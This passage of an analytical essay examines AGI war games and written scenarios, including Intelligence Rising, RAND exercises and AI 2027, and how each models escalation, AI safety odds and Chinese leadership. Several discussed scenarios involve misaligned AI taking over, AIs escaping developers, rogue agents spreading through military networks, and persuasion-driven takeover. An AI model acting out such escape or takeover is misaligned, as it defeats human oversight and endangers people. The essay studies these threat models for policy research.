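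Panda and Reddie think language models are best used to support human players. Models could draft scenarios and updates, prepare answers to questions players are likely to ask, suggest how an adversary might respond, and help facilitators judge whether an unusual move is plausible. After a game, they could search hundreds of pages of notes for patterns, such as decisions that did not match players' stated reasons. A model could also help RAND's analysts count who recommended what across dozens of runs, as long as somebody checks its work against the notes.

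## Which moves escalated the crises and which calmed them

In most of the AGI exercises and scenarios, somebody takes or recommends action that goes beyond espionage, but the kind of evidence differs. RAND's exercises produce recommendations, because everyone plays the American side and nobody responds as China. Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's exercise have opposing teams, so they produce exchanges in which one team steals a model, the other retaliates, and the first has to respond. In written scenarios, the writers choose both sides' moves.

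Without an opponent, players may recommend bolder action than they would if they had to face the response, but they may also seem calmer than they would be after several rounds of provocation. In exchanges, one unusual player or ruling can skew the results by setting off a chain of moves that no other group would have produced, as in the Singapore game of Intelligence Rising.

The table shows how far states went in the main AGI cases. "Recommended" marks the one-sided exercises.

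| Case | What triggered the crisis | Highest step between states | Main calming move | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising, 43 games | A rival close to RTAI | Nuclear strikes, in a few games | Early treaties, in few games | Usually with a dice roll for the AI's safety |
| AI Futures exercise, more than 30 runs | China running a stolen copy of an AI that programs better than humans | World war, in a few runs | A pause, which held in the Plan A run | Usually with superintelligence, misaligned in some runs |
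| Two Moonshots | A Chinese plan to build AGI, then an American company's claim to have it | Action against China's AI progress (recommended) | An entente with Beijing (recommended) | Play stopped before an outcome |
| Cyber Surprise | A Chinese AI that shut out American spies, then cyberattacks | Sabotage of the AI (recommended) | None reported | Play stopped before an outcome |
| Robot Insurgency | A deadly cyberattack of unknown origin | Mobilisation against China, if it was to blame (recommended) | Joint action with China against the AI agents (recommended) | Play stopped before an outcome |
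| AI 2027, Race | Chinese theft of Agent-2 and a growing American lead | Cyberattacks and an arms build-up | A treaty that the AIs proposed | AI killed nearly everyone |
| AI 2027, Slowdown | The same | Cyberattacks and an arms build-up | A treaty that the AIs negotiated | A coup in China and an American-led world government |
| AI 2027, variant of 2026 | A misaligned AI offering itself to dozens of countries | Armed attacks by Iran and the United States | Limited retaliation, then a bargain between AIs | A treaty that the AIs arranged |
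| Mushroom Cloud Computing | A growing American lead and limits on chip exports | A Chinese threat to take Taiwan | None | The story stops at the threat |
| The Corked Bottle | An AI accident | Secret violations of a treaty | The treaty and its monitors | Slower development, with both sides cheating |

### From theft to nuclear attack

Escalation usually began with the theft of model weights or research secrets. Governments in Intelligence Rising also used older methods, such as bribing researchers at a rival's company. A theft late in the game could lead to attacks, talks between the blocs or no response. If there was no response, both blocs went on to roll dice to determine whether their AI was safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues still regard poor security as one of the most likely causes of a full-scale conventional or nuclear war late in a race.

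Sabotage came next, usually by hacking, but it did not always stop the rival's program. In *AI 2027*, for example, American cyberattacks only slow DeepCent. A government that finds sabotage inadequate has to accept second place, negotiate or use force.

A blockade of Taiwan falls between sabotage and open war, because it cuts off a rival's chips without necessarily destroying anything. In Intelligence Rising, it slowed American companies and provoked an American response that reduced global stability, even when the two sides contained the fighting. That loss mattered later in the game, when stability was often already low. In one example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, stability starts at 7 out of 10 and falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because of unaddressed harm from AI or hostile acts between the United States and China. Everyone loses at zero, so a few more clashes could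 end the game before anybody built RTAI.

Armed attacks on laboratories and data centres mostly came near the end of the exercises. Nuclear use was even rarer. In the Singapore game, the only nuclear case described in detail, the United States used nuclear weapons in retaliation. But states did not always escalate gradually. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China goes from economic grievances to threatening an invasion.

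### A visible lead, high stakes and little time

Three conditions recur when players go beyond espionage. One side can see that the other is ahead, believes the lead will be decisive, and thinks it has little time to act. All three were present in the last turns of Intelligence Rising and in Cyber Surprise. In Two Moonshots, the lead was uncertain and players disagreed about whether it would last, so their advice was divided.

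These conditions do not always lead to an attack. China faces all three in the Race ending of *AI 2027* and keeps racing. They are also not always necessary. In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, the deaths from the attack and the fear of more attacks were enough to make participants want a forceful response if China was responsible, although nobody had told them that China was ahead in AI.

It is also hard to tell which condition matters most, because the designers usually built them into the same game. The rules of Intelligence Rising make radically transformative AI (RTAI) a way to win, and the AI Futures exercise starts about nine months before superintelligence.

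### What calmed the crises, and what failed

Early agreements have the best record in Intelligence Rising, but players seldom reached them and often broke them. In one published example, Microsoft signed a treaty not to advance AI capabilities until the safety research was complete, then secretly kept advancing them. Governments sometimes took strong action on safety in the early turns and then shifted to other goals, so there might be no one enforcing an early agreement by the time RTAI was close.

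Verification should reduce cheating, but the live games provide little evidence that it does. Players of *Intelligence Rising* rarely made audits of AI companies a priority. In the written scenarios, inspections run by humans fail to stop the cheating in *The Corked Bottle*, and neither government trusts them enough to sign a treaty in the Slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. The treaties that hold in *AI 2027* and its variant depend on AIs to design and enforce them.

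Pauses had more mixed results. Pausing before AGI or comprehensive AI services often prevented a catastrophe in Intelligence Rising, and a pause also held in the AI Futures Project's Plan A run. In the Optimal China run, Beijing could not persuade Washington to agree to a pause. The pause in the main run of Sentient Futures' adaptation soon collapsed, and the shutdown in the Washington exercise came too late. Timing and the leader's consent both seem to matter.

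The guarantee of autonomy that Gruetzemacher and colleagues propose remains untested, since no published account describes players agreeing on one.

Talking can clear up a misunderstanding much more easily than it can settle who gets RTAI first. In Robot Insurgency, the danger was that Washington would blame China for something an AI had done, and a trusted message through the back channel to Beijing that RAND's players wanted might correct that mistake. Players could communicate directly in every game of Intelligence Rising, but this did not prevent the attacks. In the last turn, the runner-up often understood the situation correctly and still did not want to lose.

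Governments would also have to communicate with their own citizens. Smith and colleagues report that two of the four groups in Robot Insurgency feared that news of a rogue AI could escalate the crisis at home. Some participants would have encouraged civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others worried that civilians would then wreck systems the government needed.

Having an advocate for safety helped in some games but was never enough. In almost every game of Intelligence Rising, at least one team argued for safety, sometimes starting halfway through. The facilitators acknowledge that these teams may have been expressing the players' own views or cynically trying to gain soft power.

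### Earlier crisis games without AGI

Senior American officials played many war games about possible nuclear war during the Cold War. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) uses declassified records of these games to study why players decided against nuclear attacks. The players wanted to avoid nuclear retaliation, but some also worried about their reputations or thought that conventional weapons would work better.

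The first two reasons are weaker at the end of an AGI race. A team that expects to lose its independence has less to fear from retaliation, and its reputation matters little if the winner will control the future. A game of Intelligence Rising may also end before the team suffers retaliation or a loss of reputation. The third reason may still apply, since hacking gives players another way to stop a rival.

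Not all the early games showed restraint. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes the "Cold War Games" that mathematicians and social scientists developed at RAND in the 1950s. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. Escalation in a crisis game without AGI therefore depends partly on who designs and plays it, so we can't treat any single level as normal.

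A more recent series provides better numbers. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour takes over a contested region. In the second, it invades, moves its nuclear forces and considers using them first.

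The researchers randomly gave some teams a way to hack the neighbour's nuclear command network and cut off its ability to launch. Some teams learned that the neighbour could do the same to them. Others had both the tool and the weakness, or neither. Every team then chose from 16 possible actions and wrote a plan. Nobody played the neighbour, so the researchers could compare the plans directly. Like RAND's exercises, the game recorded what people would do first, not how a crisis would unfold.

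No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9 per cent did in the second. The share of plans that put nuclear forces on alert rose from 33 per cent in the first scenario to 81 per cent in the second. In the second scenario, 85 per cent of plans also included air attacks and 78 per cent included naval attacks.

None of the teams that had only the weakness used nuclear weapons, although Schneider and colleagues had expected that a vulnerable team might launch early, before it lost the ability to do so. Some players on these teams explained that they doubted the weapons would work. In the second scenario, 21 per cent of teams that had only the hacking tool used nuclear weapons, compared with 11 per cent of teams that had both the tool and the weakness. Confidence in the tool seems to have led to nuclear use more often than fear of an attack did.

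The hacking tool also encouraged wider attacks. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to disable or destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces, and all but four of those plans included hacking the command network. Over 30 per cent of the teams without the tool wrote it into their plans anyway. Many players thought the tool was less escalatory than other options, and players of Intelligence Rising had a similar view of hacking in general.

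This suggests a fourth condition for escalation in AGI games, a belief that the attack will work. Players often had this belief in Intelligence Rising, where one bloc could lead in AI while the other led in cyber power. Its absence may help explain why Beijing does not attack in *AI 2027*. China has plenty of reason to stop OpenBrain but no obvious way to do so, since even taking Taiwan would leave the Americans with the chips they already have.

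Some vulnerable teams also gave lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or planned to automate the decision, so that an attack on the command network would not disarm them. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the enemy had only hacked the network. A government that feared an AI-assisted cyberattack might do the same. Such measures would look defensive but could turn a false alarm or an act of sabotage into a nuclear war.

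### Whether AGI games escalate more

The available numbers do not show that nuclear use is more common in AGI games than in other war games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report nuclear use in "a few" of 43 games. If that means three to five, the share is 7 to 12 per cent, close to the 9 per cent of teams in Schneider and colleagues' second scenario. However, the first rate is per game, and a game of Intelligence Rising has two governments. If two teams each had an independent 9 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons, at least one would do so in about 17 per cent of games, even in a single round.

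On the other hand, the second scenario starts with an invasion and a nuclear threat, while Intelligence Rising starts in peacetime. Going from peacetime to nuclear war could count as a larger escalation. But Intelligence Rising covers about a decade of story time, which gives the players many more chances to get into a war. The rules and participants also differ, so comparing the two figures cannot isolate the effect of AGI.

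Cyberattacks were common in both kinds of game. The games differed more clearly in what started the fighting. Schneider and colleagues' players were responding to an invasion, whereas players in an AGI race sometimes attacked a country because of what it was about to build.

### Whether the threat of sabotage prevents a race

If states are so willing to sabotage a rival's AI, the threat of sabotage might deter anyone from trying to dominate. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this idea "mutual assured AI malfunction". *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes it as a counterpart to nuclear mutual assured destruction, in which rivals would respond to an aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The games support the premise that rivals would attack,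 but offer little evidence that the threat would deter the leader. In quite a few games of Intelligence Rising, the runner-up attacked because the leader had kept going. However, some teams may have held back out of fear without anyone noticing, and the published accounts do not describe a game in which both sides announced a policy of sabotage beforehand.

Schneider and colleagues' game provides a rough test of whether shared vulnerability discourages cyberattacks. In the first, milder scenario, 45 per cent of the teams that had only the hacking tool used it, compared with about half that share of the teams that were also vulnerable. In the second, 92 per cent of the vulnerable teams used it, compared with 82 per cent of the others. Some vulnerable teams said they needed to act because their own network was at risk. The target was a nuclear command system, not an AI project, but the result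 suggests that a threat that restrains a government in a mild crisis may push it to strike first in a severe one.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a mathematical model in which the United States and China play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, so both choose sabotage. The threat of sabotage cannot deter a race under these conditions, because holding back does not make a country any safer from attack. Deterrence works only if a country that stops racing can expect its rival to stop the sabotage. Teams in Intelligence Rising hacked each other from the early turns, long before anyone was close to RTAI, so a leader who slowed down had little reason to expect the hacking to stop.

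## How a game decides what an unknown AGI can do

Players who consider attacking a rival's AI programme are responding to a machine that nobody has built. In a conventional naval war game, the designer can look up how far a missile flies and estimate from tests and past wars how many will get through. Some of the figures will be wrong, but other people can check them. There are no comparable records for AGI, so someone must decide whether it can break into a nuclear command network, invent a weapon in a month or escape from its developers. That decision can determine the outcome before the players do anything.

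*Shall We Play a Game?*, by Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, reviews 100 works on AI in war games and classifies games by how freely players can choose their moves and how freely the adjudicator can decide the results. In chess, fixed rules govern both. In a seminar game, players can propose anything they can put into words, and an expert judges what happens. The expert can handle a move no designer foresaw, but in some games the players can then negotiate over the result. In an AGI game, a player who works at an AI company might win that negotiation because nobody else feels able to contradict them.

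### A technology tree and dice

The technology tree in Intelligence Rising fixes which discoveries lead to radically transformative AI (RTAI), so the designers make the game's main assumption. Players can see much of the tree on the board but may still misread it. In the Singapore game, Alphabet's player thought his research would be enough to produce AGI, then found that he needed one more step.

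A visible tree also gives players knowledge that governments would lack. The person who played China in that game said afterwards that real leaders would not find it so obvious that Alphabet was working on an AI that would take over the world. China attacked California based on that knowledge, whereas a real Chinese government would have had to act on a disputed intelligence report.

The facilitator of the Singapore game rolled a ten-sided die to decide whether a deployed RTAI system was safe. Players expect completed safety research to improve their chances, and Alphabet's player counted on this. But someone has to decide how many winning faces the research adds to the die, without any evidence of how much a given method would help with a real AGI. Players know the roll is coming, but they may have only a rough idea of the odds.

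The game also has to last until that roll. Global stability often falls from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. At about one and a half points a turn, it would reach zero around the sixth turn, when most sessions are ending anyway. The facilitator judges how many points to deduct for events such as a riot or a sunken ship. Deducting one point less each turn would leave stability at 5 or 6 by the fourth turn, and a late clash over Taiwan would be much less likely to end the game.

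Secretly asking each party to a treaty whether it will comply leaves more to the players, though the facilitator must still decide what a cheat gains and whether anyone notices. It may also make treaties look more fragile than they are. The question suggests cheating to players who might not have thought of it, and it gives every signatory a separate opportunity to break the agreement. If four signatories each have an independent 80 per cent chance of complying, all four comply only 41 per cent of the time. A player can also cheat with one word, while a real government would have to find people willing to do the work and then hide it for years.

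### How the safety rule makes a race look dangerous

The safety roll alone can make a race look dangerous. Suppose each deployed system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe, the systems succeed or fail independently, and a single unsafe one ruins the outcome for everyone. The chance of a good ending is 70 per cent with one deployer, 49 per cent (0.7 × 0.7) with two, and 34 per cent with three. It falls even though no team neglects safety or attacks anyone, because each team rolls separately and all of them have to succeed.

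Real systems would probably not be independent. AI companies use similar methods, hire each other's researchers and read much of the same research, so a flaw in one system may well be present in the others. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the systems share whatever makes them safe or unsafe. If they do, one roll covers them all; otherwise each system gets its own roll. With two deployers, the chance of a good ending is then about 60 per cent, halfway between 70 per cent for a shared roll and 49 per cent for separate rolls.

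| Relation between the systems | One deployer | Two deployers | Three deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always independent | 70% | 49% | 34% |
| Shared fate half the time | 70% | 60% | 52% |
| Always a shared fate | 70% | 70% | 70% |

If China copies a finished American model and runs it unchanged, both countries have the same system, and there is little reason to roll twice. Some of the danger that theft creates in Intelligence Rising may therefore come from rolling separately for each country. But a thief might retrain the model or run it with fewer precautions, which would add some risk, so the right figure is probably between the top and bottom rows.

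The assumption that one unsafe system ruins everything matters as much as the assumption of independence. With two independent deployers, both systems are safe in 49 per cent of cases, and exactly one is safe in another 42 per cent. If a safe system could stop an unsafe one half the time, half of those mixed cases would end well, raising the share of good outcomes to 70 per cent, the same as for one deployer. If a safe system could always stop an unsafe one, the share would be 91 per cent, and a second deployer would make the world safer.

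Races may still be dangerous because hurried teams skip safety work. Say a single developer with plenty of time would have a 90 per cent chance of building a safe system, and hurrying would cut this to 70 per cent. If a second hurried developer made an independent roll at the same odds, the chance that both systems were safe would be 49 per cent. The first drop, of 20 percentage points, comes from how the players behave, and the second, of 21 points, comes from how the game combines their results. An organiser who reports only the final 49 per cent doesn't separate these two effects.

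### A script that players cannot test

RAND's designers write down what the AI has done so far, and the game then uses no dice or rulings. They vary the level of AI between scenarios to suit the problem they want players to face. Smith and colleagues told players to assume that vulnerabilities would stay comparable to today's, so a group can face a very advanced AI in a world whose defences have hardly improved. In reality, the same advances might also have given defenders better tools.

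In Robot Insurgency, the designers chose to emphasise loss of control over AI, although they considered it unclear how this might happen. Many participants doubted that any response would be effective because the designers had let the agents spread so far by the second turn. It is still useful to know what officials would want in such a situation, but the exercise provides no evidence on how likely the situation is. A group that recommends isolating data centres also never learns whether this would have stopped the agents.

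Players can question the expert who briefs them, and the answers may work much like rulings. If one expert says the agents could probably enter military networks, the group will plan for that. Another expert might give the next group a more reassuring answer. The organisers could check for this by recording the questions and answers in each run.

In Two Moonshots, the advice that Predd and colleagues recorded depended on what participants took AGI to be, so each player in effect supplied the decisive assumption. Players in the same group may have been discussing different systems. This is realistic, since a president's advisers would probably do the same. It also means that two groups can disagree about policy because they imagined different AIs, even if they would agree once told what the system could do.

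A designer can reduce the guesswork by choosing a less advanced AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions that used RAND's method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials acted as a cabinet in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The organisers based the exercises on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by an international group of experts. Researchers already study how criminals use AI for hacking, so outsiders can judge whether FlowGPT is plausible. But such an exercise reveals little about how the same officials would respond to AGI.

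### A person playing the AI

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, the AI's player draws the AI's goals from a distribution that includes aligned goals, misaligned goals and mixtures of the two. The organisers decide how common each kind is. The other players know that the AI might be misaligned, but they have to infer its goals from its behaviour.

The distribution of AI goals strongly affects how often the game ends badly. If a misaligned AI takes over in 90 per cent of its games and an aligned one never does, the AI will take over in 30 per cent of all games when a third of the draws are misaligned, and in 60 per cent when two thirds are, even if the humans play the same way. Comparing variants such as Plan A and Optimal China would be easier if the organisers gave the AI the same goals in both.

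The AI's abilities improve at roughly the pace of *AI 2027*, and the facilitator judges whether a particular plan works. Persuasion is especially hard to judge. In the Optimal China run, a participant concluded that an AI that was very good at persuasion, but not yet superhuman at it, could use it to take over. If the AI's player has to win over the other players by talking to them, the AI is only as persuasive as that person. If the facilitator instead rules that a president believes the AI, the facilitator has assumed that the AI is that persuasive, so the game isn't evidence that it would be.

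One person also cannot play millions of AIs with different instructions, so the participants in that run concentrated on a few large groups. In one phase, the leading company kept its newest model to itself, and one AI with nearly half the world's computing power was far ahead of the rest. In another, the public could use the most advanced models, but this hardly affected the outcome. A participant thought the public's AIs might have mattered if there had been a pause. Treating them as minor could therefore bias the game's results about pauses in particular, since those AIs might help enforce a pause or help people evade it.

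### An author's forecast

In a written scenario, the authors choose all the assumptions and can publish their reasons, as the AI Futures Project did. AI 2027 acknowledges in a footnote that its writers disagreed somewhat about timing and that their median date for AGI was later than the story's. A reader who misses the footnote sees only one timetable, with no sign of the disagreement.

A forecaster's past record gives readers some way to judge such assumptions. AI 2027 notes that Kokotajlo's less thorough scenario from 2021 anticipated the rise of chatbots, models that reason step by step, strict export controls on AI chips and training runs that cost US$100 million. Those forecasts were good, but they covered the industry and its regulation over a few years. They are weaker evidence that he can judge how fast a superintelligence would build a robot army, since nobody has a record of forecasting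 that.

### Better adjudication and its costs

The most informative remedy is to run the same crisis under several assumptions about what the AI can do. Groups could face a system that finds software flaws slightly faster than people do, one that finds nearly all of them, or one that can also act without instructions. If most groups recommended sabotage in all three versions, that result would depend less on the designer's assumptions about the AI.

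Running a game repeatedly mainly takes people's time. The runs that Girven counted took roughly 27 player hours each, so six runs at each of three capability levels would take about 485 hours. Even then, an organiser could detect only very large differences between levels. If 30 per cent of groups recommended sabotage against the weaker AI and 60 per cent against the stronger one, the organiser would need about 42 groups at each of those two levels for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. That would take nearly 2,300 player hours.

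A game is far cheaper to repeat with language models than with human players. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, Hogan and Brennen (2024) had a model play the leaders of two fictional countries that wanted the same province. They ran the crisis 20 times for each combination of personalities. Armed conflict broke out once when both leaders wanted peace above all, four times when one was a hawk, and 14 times when both were. An organiser could vary an AI's powers in the same way. But the difference between one conflict and four could easily be due to chance, and Hogan and Brennen warn against relying on the raw probabilities. The carrier game near Taiwan also showed that models do not reliably make the same choices as human experts.

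For Intelligence Rising's endings, an even easier method would take almost no extra work. Because the safety roll comes last, the organisers could record how many teams deployed RTAI and how much safety research each had done, then recalculate the chance of a good ending under different odds. This would not show how the players would have behaved if they had known those odds. A team that expected a 95 per cent chance of safety might have raced even harder.

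Publishing the rules would let outsiders do such calculations themselves. In 2021 the introductory slides for Intelligence Rising were public, but many of its rules were still under development, and only the developers knew them. Secrecy has some benefits, because players who know exactly how an adjudicator scores a move may try to exploit the scoring, and anyone who has read the script of Robot Insurgency knows from the start that AI agents are responsible. But some players learn the rules anyway, and China's player in the Singapore game thought his earlier experience had given him a slightly unfair advantage. Organisers could avoid most of the problem by publishing the rules after a series ends, though they would then need a new scenario for the next series.

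Another remedy is to have different people design and adjudicate the game. When designers also adjudicate, as in Intelligence Rising, what they want players to learn may influence their rulings, even if they try to be fair. Separate adjudicators cost more, need training, and may misunderstand why a rule exists. They also know no more than the designers about what AGI could do. Matlin and colleagues use the term semi-rigid adjudication for a compromise in which fixed rules normally decide the outcome but an adjudicator may override them. If adjudicators recorded each override and the reason for it, readers could see which results depended on overrides.

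A language model could also adjudicate. In Hogan and Brennen's system, it receives both sides' plans, combines them into an account of what happens next and adds unexpected consequences. When this goes wrong, the model usually repeats an earlier account or invents plans that the players never made. Hogan and Brennen consider some invention essential, since an adjudicator has to make up events that nobody ordered. In deciding what an AGI can do, though, a model would presumably draw on existing writing about AGI, including scenarios like *AI 2027*. It might repeat the assumptions in that writing while appearing neutral.

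Finally, organisers could ask a panel of experts to estimate the AI's abilities or the odds of safety before play begins. They should keep the individual estimates as well as the average. If three experts put a system's chance of being safe at 50, 70 and 90 per cent, the average is 70. Squaring it gives two deployers a 49 per cent chance of a good ending. But if the organisers pick one expert's estimate at random for each game and apply it to both systems, the chance over many games is about 52 per cent. With three deployers, it is 40 per cent instead of 34. Sharing an estimate links the rolls, because if the pessimist is right about how hard safety is, every team is likely to have trouble.

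A panel takes up the time of experts who are in demand, and their estimates may differ too much to be much help. Experts who work mainly on catastrophic risks would probably give lower odds of safety than experts from AI companies, so the organisers would have to publish who took part and what each estimated.

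## How Chinese leaders are portrayed

Someone has to decide how China's leaders think in an AGI game, and that person is usually an American or European player, scriptwriter or scenario author. Their choice can matter more than the AI's abilities, as China's posture did in the carrier game near Taiwan.

### Two opposite mistakes

Intelligence agencies have long worried about misjudging how foreign leaders think. Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) republished articles from 1978 to 1986 that applied cognitive psychology to the work of CIA analysts. *Cognitive traps for intelligence analysis*, an encyclopaedia article that starts from his book, describes mirror imaging as an analyst's assumption that the people being studied think like the analyst. An American player is mirror imaging if he assumes that Xi Jinping would bomb a rival's data centre to avoid coming second only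 because the player would do so.

The opposite mistake is to treat the adversary as a single, unified actor. A list of common errors from the Nautilus Institute (2012) includes crediting other organisations with more planning, coordination and centralisation than they have. According to the list, others make the same mistake about us. Chinese officials might therefore see a new American chip restriction, a company's product launch and a senator's speech as parts of one plan.

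A player can wrongly assume both that Chinese leaders want what American leaders would want and that they pursue it without Washington's quarrels. In a crisis over AGI, these assumptions make China seem to have both a motive and the ability to act on it. Players who think AGI will be decisive may assume that Chinese leaders agree. If they also assume that the Chinese state carries out its leaders' plans without internal conflict, they may think a US$200 billion programme is close to success as soon as they hear of it, and that Chinese leaders ordered an AI's escape from a Chinese laboratory.

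### China in the AGI cases

| Case | Who decided what China did | How its leaders come across |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Players, at mostly British and American venues | Steadier and more safety-minded than the Americans, and close to their company |
| RAND's Day After exercises | The scriptwriters | A source of threatening events, with motives that players must guess |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | RAND's authors | Afraid of permanent inferiority and willing to gamble |
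| AI 2027 | Its authors | Slow to join the race, then always behind |
| Optimal China | A player, in a variant that fixed the government's character | Competent and worried about AI |
| AI 2040 | The AI Futures Project | A partner in delaying superintelligence |

These portrayals differ so much that they cannot all be good likenesses of one government, though each might fit it in some circumstances.

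China looks steady in Intelligence Rising partly because of the rules. Its team faces no elections and needs no extra rolls to nationalise a company, so the same impulsive person would probably look steadier playing China. China's concern for safety may have come from the players, many of whom worked or were training in the field. That concern did not make China peaceful. In the Singapore game, the Chinese government attacked Alphabet's headquarters before it spent years checking its AI.

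*AI 2027* portrays China's General Secretary as a leader who has long wanted the country to concentrate on manufacturing, looks down on American "post-industrial decadence" and distrusts software companies. He backs a national AI effort only after Party hawks warn him that he can no longer ignore the race. From then on, Beijing mostly reacts, whether it is stealing a model, weighing action against Taiwan or seeking a treaty.

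The story may contain both of the mistakes that analysts warn about. When the two governments plan for superintelligence in August 2027, China "comes to many of the same conclusions" as the United States, and each capital has hawks and advocates of a treaty. But the Americans also have a whistleblower, subpoenas from Congress and a committee that splits six to four, while China's best researchers merge into one collective within about a year. Taking data centres from unwilling American companies would be "a huge political and legal nightmare", according to a footnote. Some Chinese companies do not want to hand over all their computing power either, according to another footnote, but by the end of 2026 more than 90 per cent of new chips go to the national project.

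In Intelligence Rising, caution looks like a lasting trait of the Chinese team. In AI 2027, Beijing wants an agreement largely because it is losing, so it might lose interest in keeping one if it caught up. An American president would therefore want much stronger verification in the AI 2027 scenario.

The AI Futures Project assumed the friendly portrayals in Optimal China and *AI 2040* rather than forecasting them. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. He notes that the individual authors gave their plan a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and gave the agreement about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within ten years. The objection applies to both governments, since the plan needs Washington to change at least as much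 as Beijing.

### Washington staff as Chinese commanders

In the autumn of 2025, the Hoover Institution ran a game in Washington in which a bipartisan group of American staffers and China policy specialists played vice chairs of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. Their task was to advise President Xi. The Vox correspondent Joshua Keating, who was one of the players, described the session in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026).

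The game was set in May 2026. The United States had announced a package of missiles for Taiwan, China had responded with huge military exercises, and an American aircraft carrier had arrived with Australian and Japanese forces. The commander of the Chinese naval force asked to switch on an AI hub that could coordinate all his ships' defences and fire on threats. The hub had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. After a tense discussion, the players approved the request on condition that a human gave the final order to fire. A few days later the hub malfunctioned and killed Americans, and Washington moved towards an alliance with Taiwan.

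Every group that played kept a human in control of the system, however dangerous the crisis became. This matches how the Chinese military describes itself. According to Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, the armed forces' official newspaper has insisted for years that AI may sort data and draft options but that authority and responsibility belong to the human commander. However, many American officers would say the same about their own forces, so the choice doesn't show whether the players understood Chinese doctrine or did what they would have done as Americans. To tell the difference, an organiser would need to give players a decision on which Chinese and American practice differ.

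The structure of command may be one difference between the game and real Chinese decision-making. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that only the commission's chairman, who is also the Party's general secretary, can authorize the launch of Chinese nuclear weapons. Keating's group debated until it reached a joint recommendation, much as presidential advisers would in one of RAND's exercises. Real vice chairs might first try to work out what Xi wanted to hear. Keating had agreed not to name or quote the players, so his account does not show whether the China specialists raised this point or argued differently from the others.

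Briefing material also affects how players portray Chinese leaders. A player brief from the Hoover Institution (2023), probably for an earlier form of the game, describes a People's Daily article that calls a meeting between the American secretary of state and Taiwan's foreign minister a "blatant act of hostility", and then large Chinese military exercises. Players who know Beijing mainly through its state newspaper and troop movements will find it easier to play a unified state than a group of leaders who disagree. The encyclopaedia article on cognitive traps describes a related error, in which analysts mistake their information about people for the people themselves.

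### Whether Beijing is racing to AGI

Critics of the portrayal of China as racing to AGI say that it describes American ambitions better than Chinese ones. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a forum post from April 2025, summarises two such assessments. Garrison Lovely's analysis from November 2024 found no substantial proof that China was racing to AGI. A ChinaTalk debate from April 2025 favoured the sceptics, on the grounds that private companies led Chinese AI development, officials focused on practical uses and nothing resembled a Manhattan Project for AGI. ChinaTalk warned that this could change.

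*Wuhan's AI Development*, a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), documents Chinese institutions that explicitly pursue AGI. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan revealed plans for a platform to build it on. Their approach combines large models with agents that learn by interacting with natural environments, and CSET reports plans to extend it nationwide. This is good evidence that state-linked bodies want AGI, but weaker evidence that China's top leaders expect whoever builds it first to dominate, the belief that drives the crises in most of the games.

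Xi gave a major speech on AI in July 2026. CSIS's *Red Kraken* (2026), an article about a war game, says he cast Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order, and concludes that China had declared its intention to dominate the United States in the AI race. That conclusion goes further than the description, because a government could try to lead a global order by writing standards and selling cheap systems abroad, without a crash programme to build AGI. Still, the speech suggests that portraying Chinese leaders as uninterested in AI would be out of date.

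Much of the sceptics' evidence is compatible with AI 2027, because it describes China in late 2024 and early 2025, when the scenario's General Secretary was also unconvinced. The sceptics disagree with the scenario about whether he would change his mind. In AI 2027, he does so in mid-2026 because he sees that China is falling behind. If American leaders announce a race because they believe Beijing has already joined it, they might give him a reason to change his mind.

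The espionage in AI 2027 is easier to defend. CSIS calls China the world's most prolific state hacker, citing the groups Volt Typhoon and Silk Typhoon. Volt Typhoon kept access to American communications, energy, transport and water systems, apparently to prepare for a crisis. Microsoft reported in 2025 that Silk Typhoon had tried to break into IT service providers to reach their customers. Neither case involves stealing model weights, but a player who has China try it is drawing on how China already behaves. Players of Intelligence Rising had nearly everyone steal, so the more doubtful part of AI 2027 is that only China steals successfully.

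### What Chinese readers objected to

The forum post on Chinese coverage examined nine items from the days after AI 2027 appeared. The most active was a thread on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, with more than 36 responses and about 155,000 views. Many commenters objected to the portrayal of China as the antagonist. One linked the forecast to an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" around OpenAI and criticised its treatment of chip controls, while others suspected it was meant to influence American policy. Another took it more seriously because of Kokotajlo's record as a forecaster.

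These commenters were members of the public, so their comments are weak evidence of what Chinese officials or AI researchers think. Some responded by urging their government to take Taiwan or be tougher on the United States. A hostile portrayal can thus harden opinion in the country it describes, and a Chinese player in an exercise would not necessarily play Beijing more gently.

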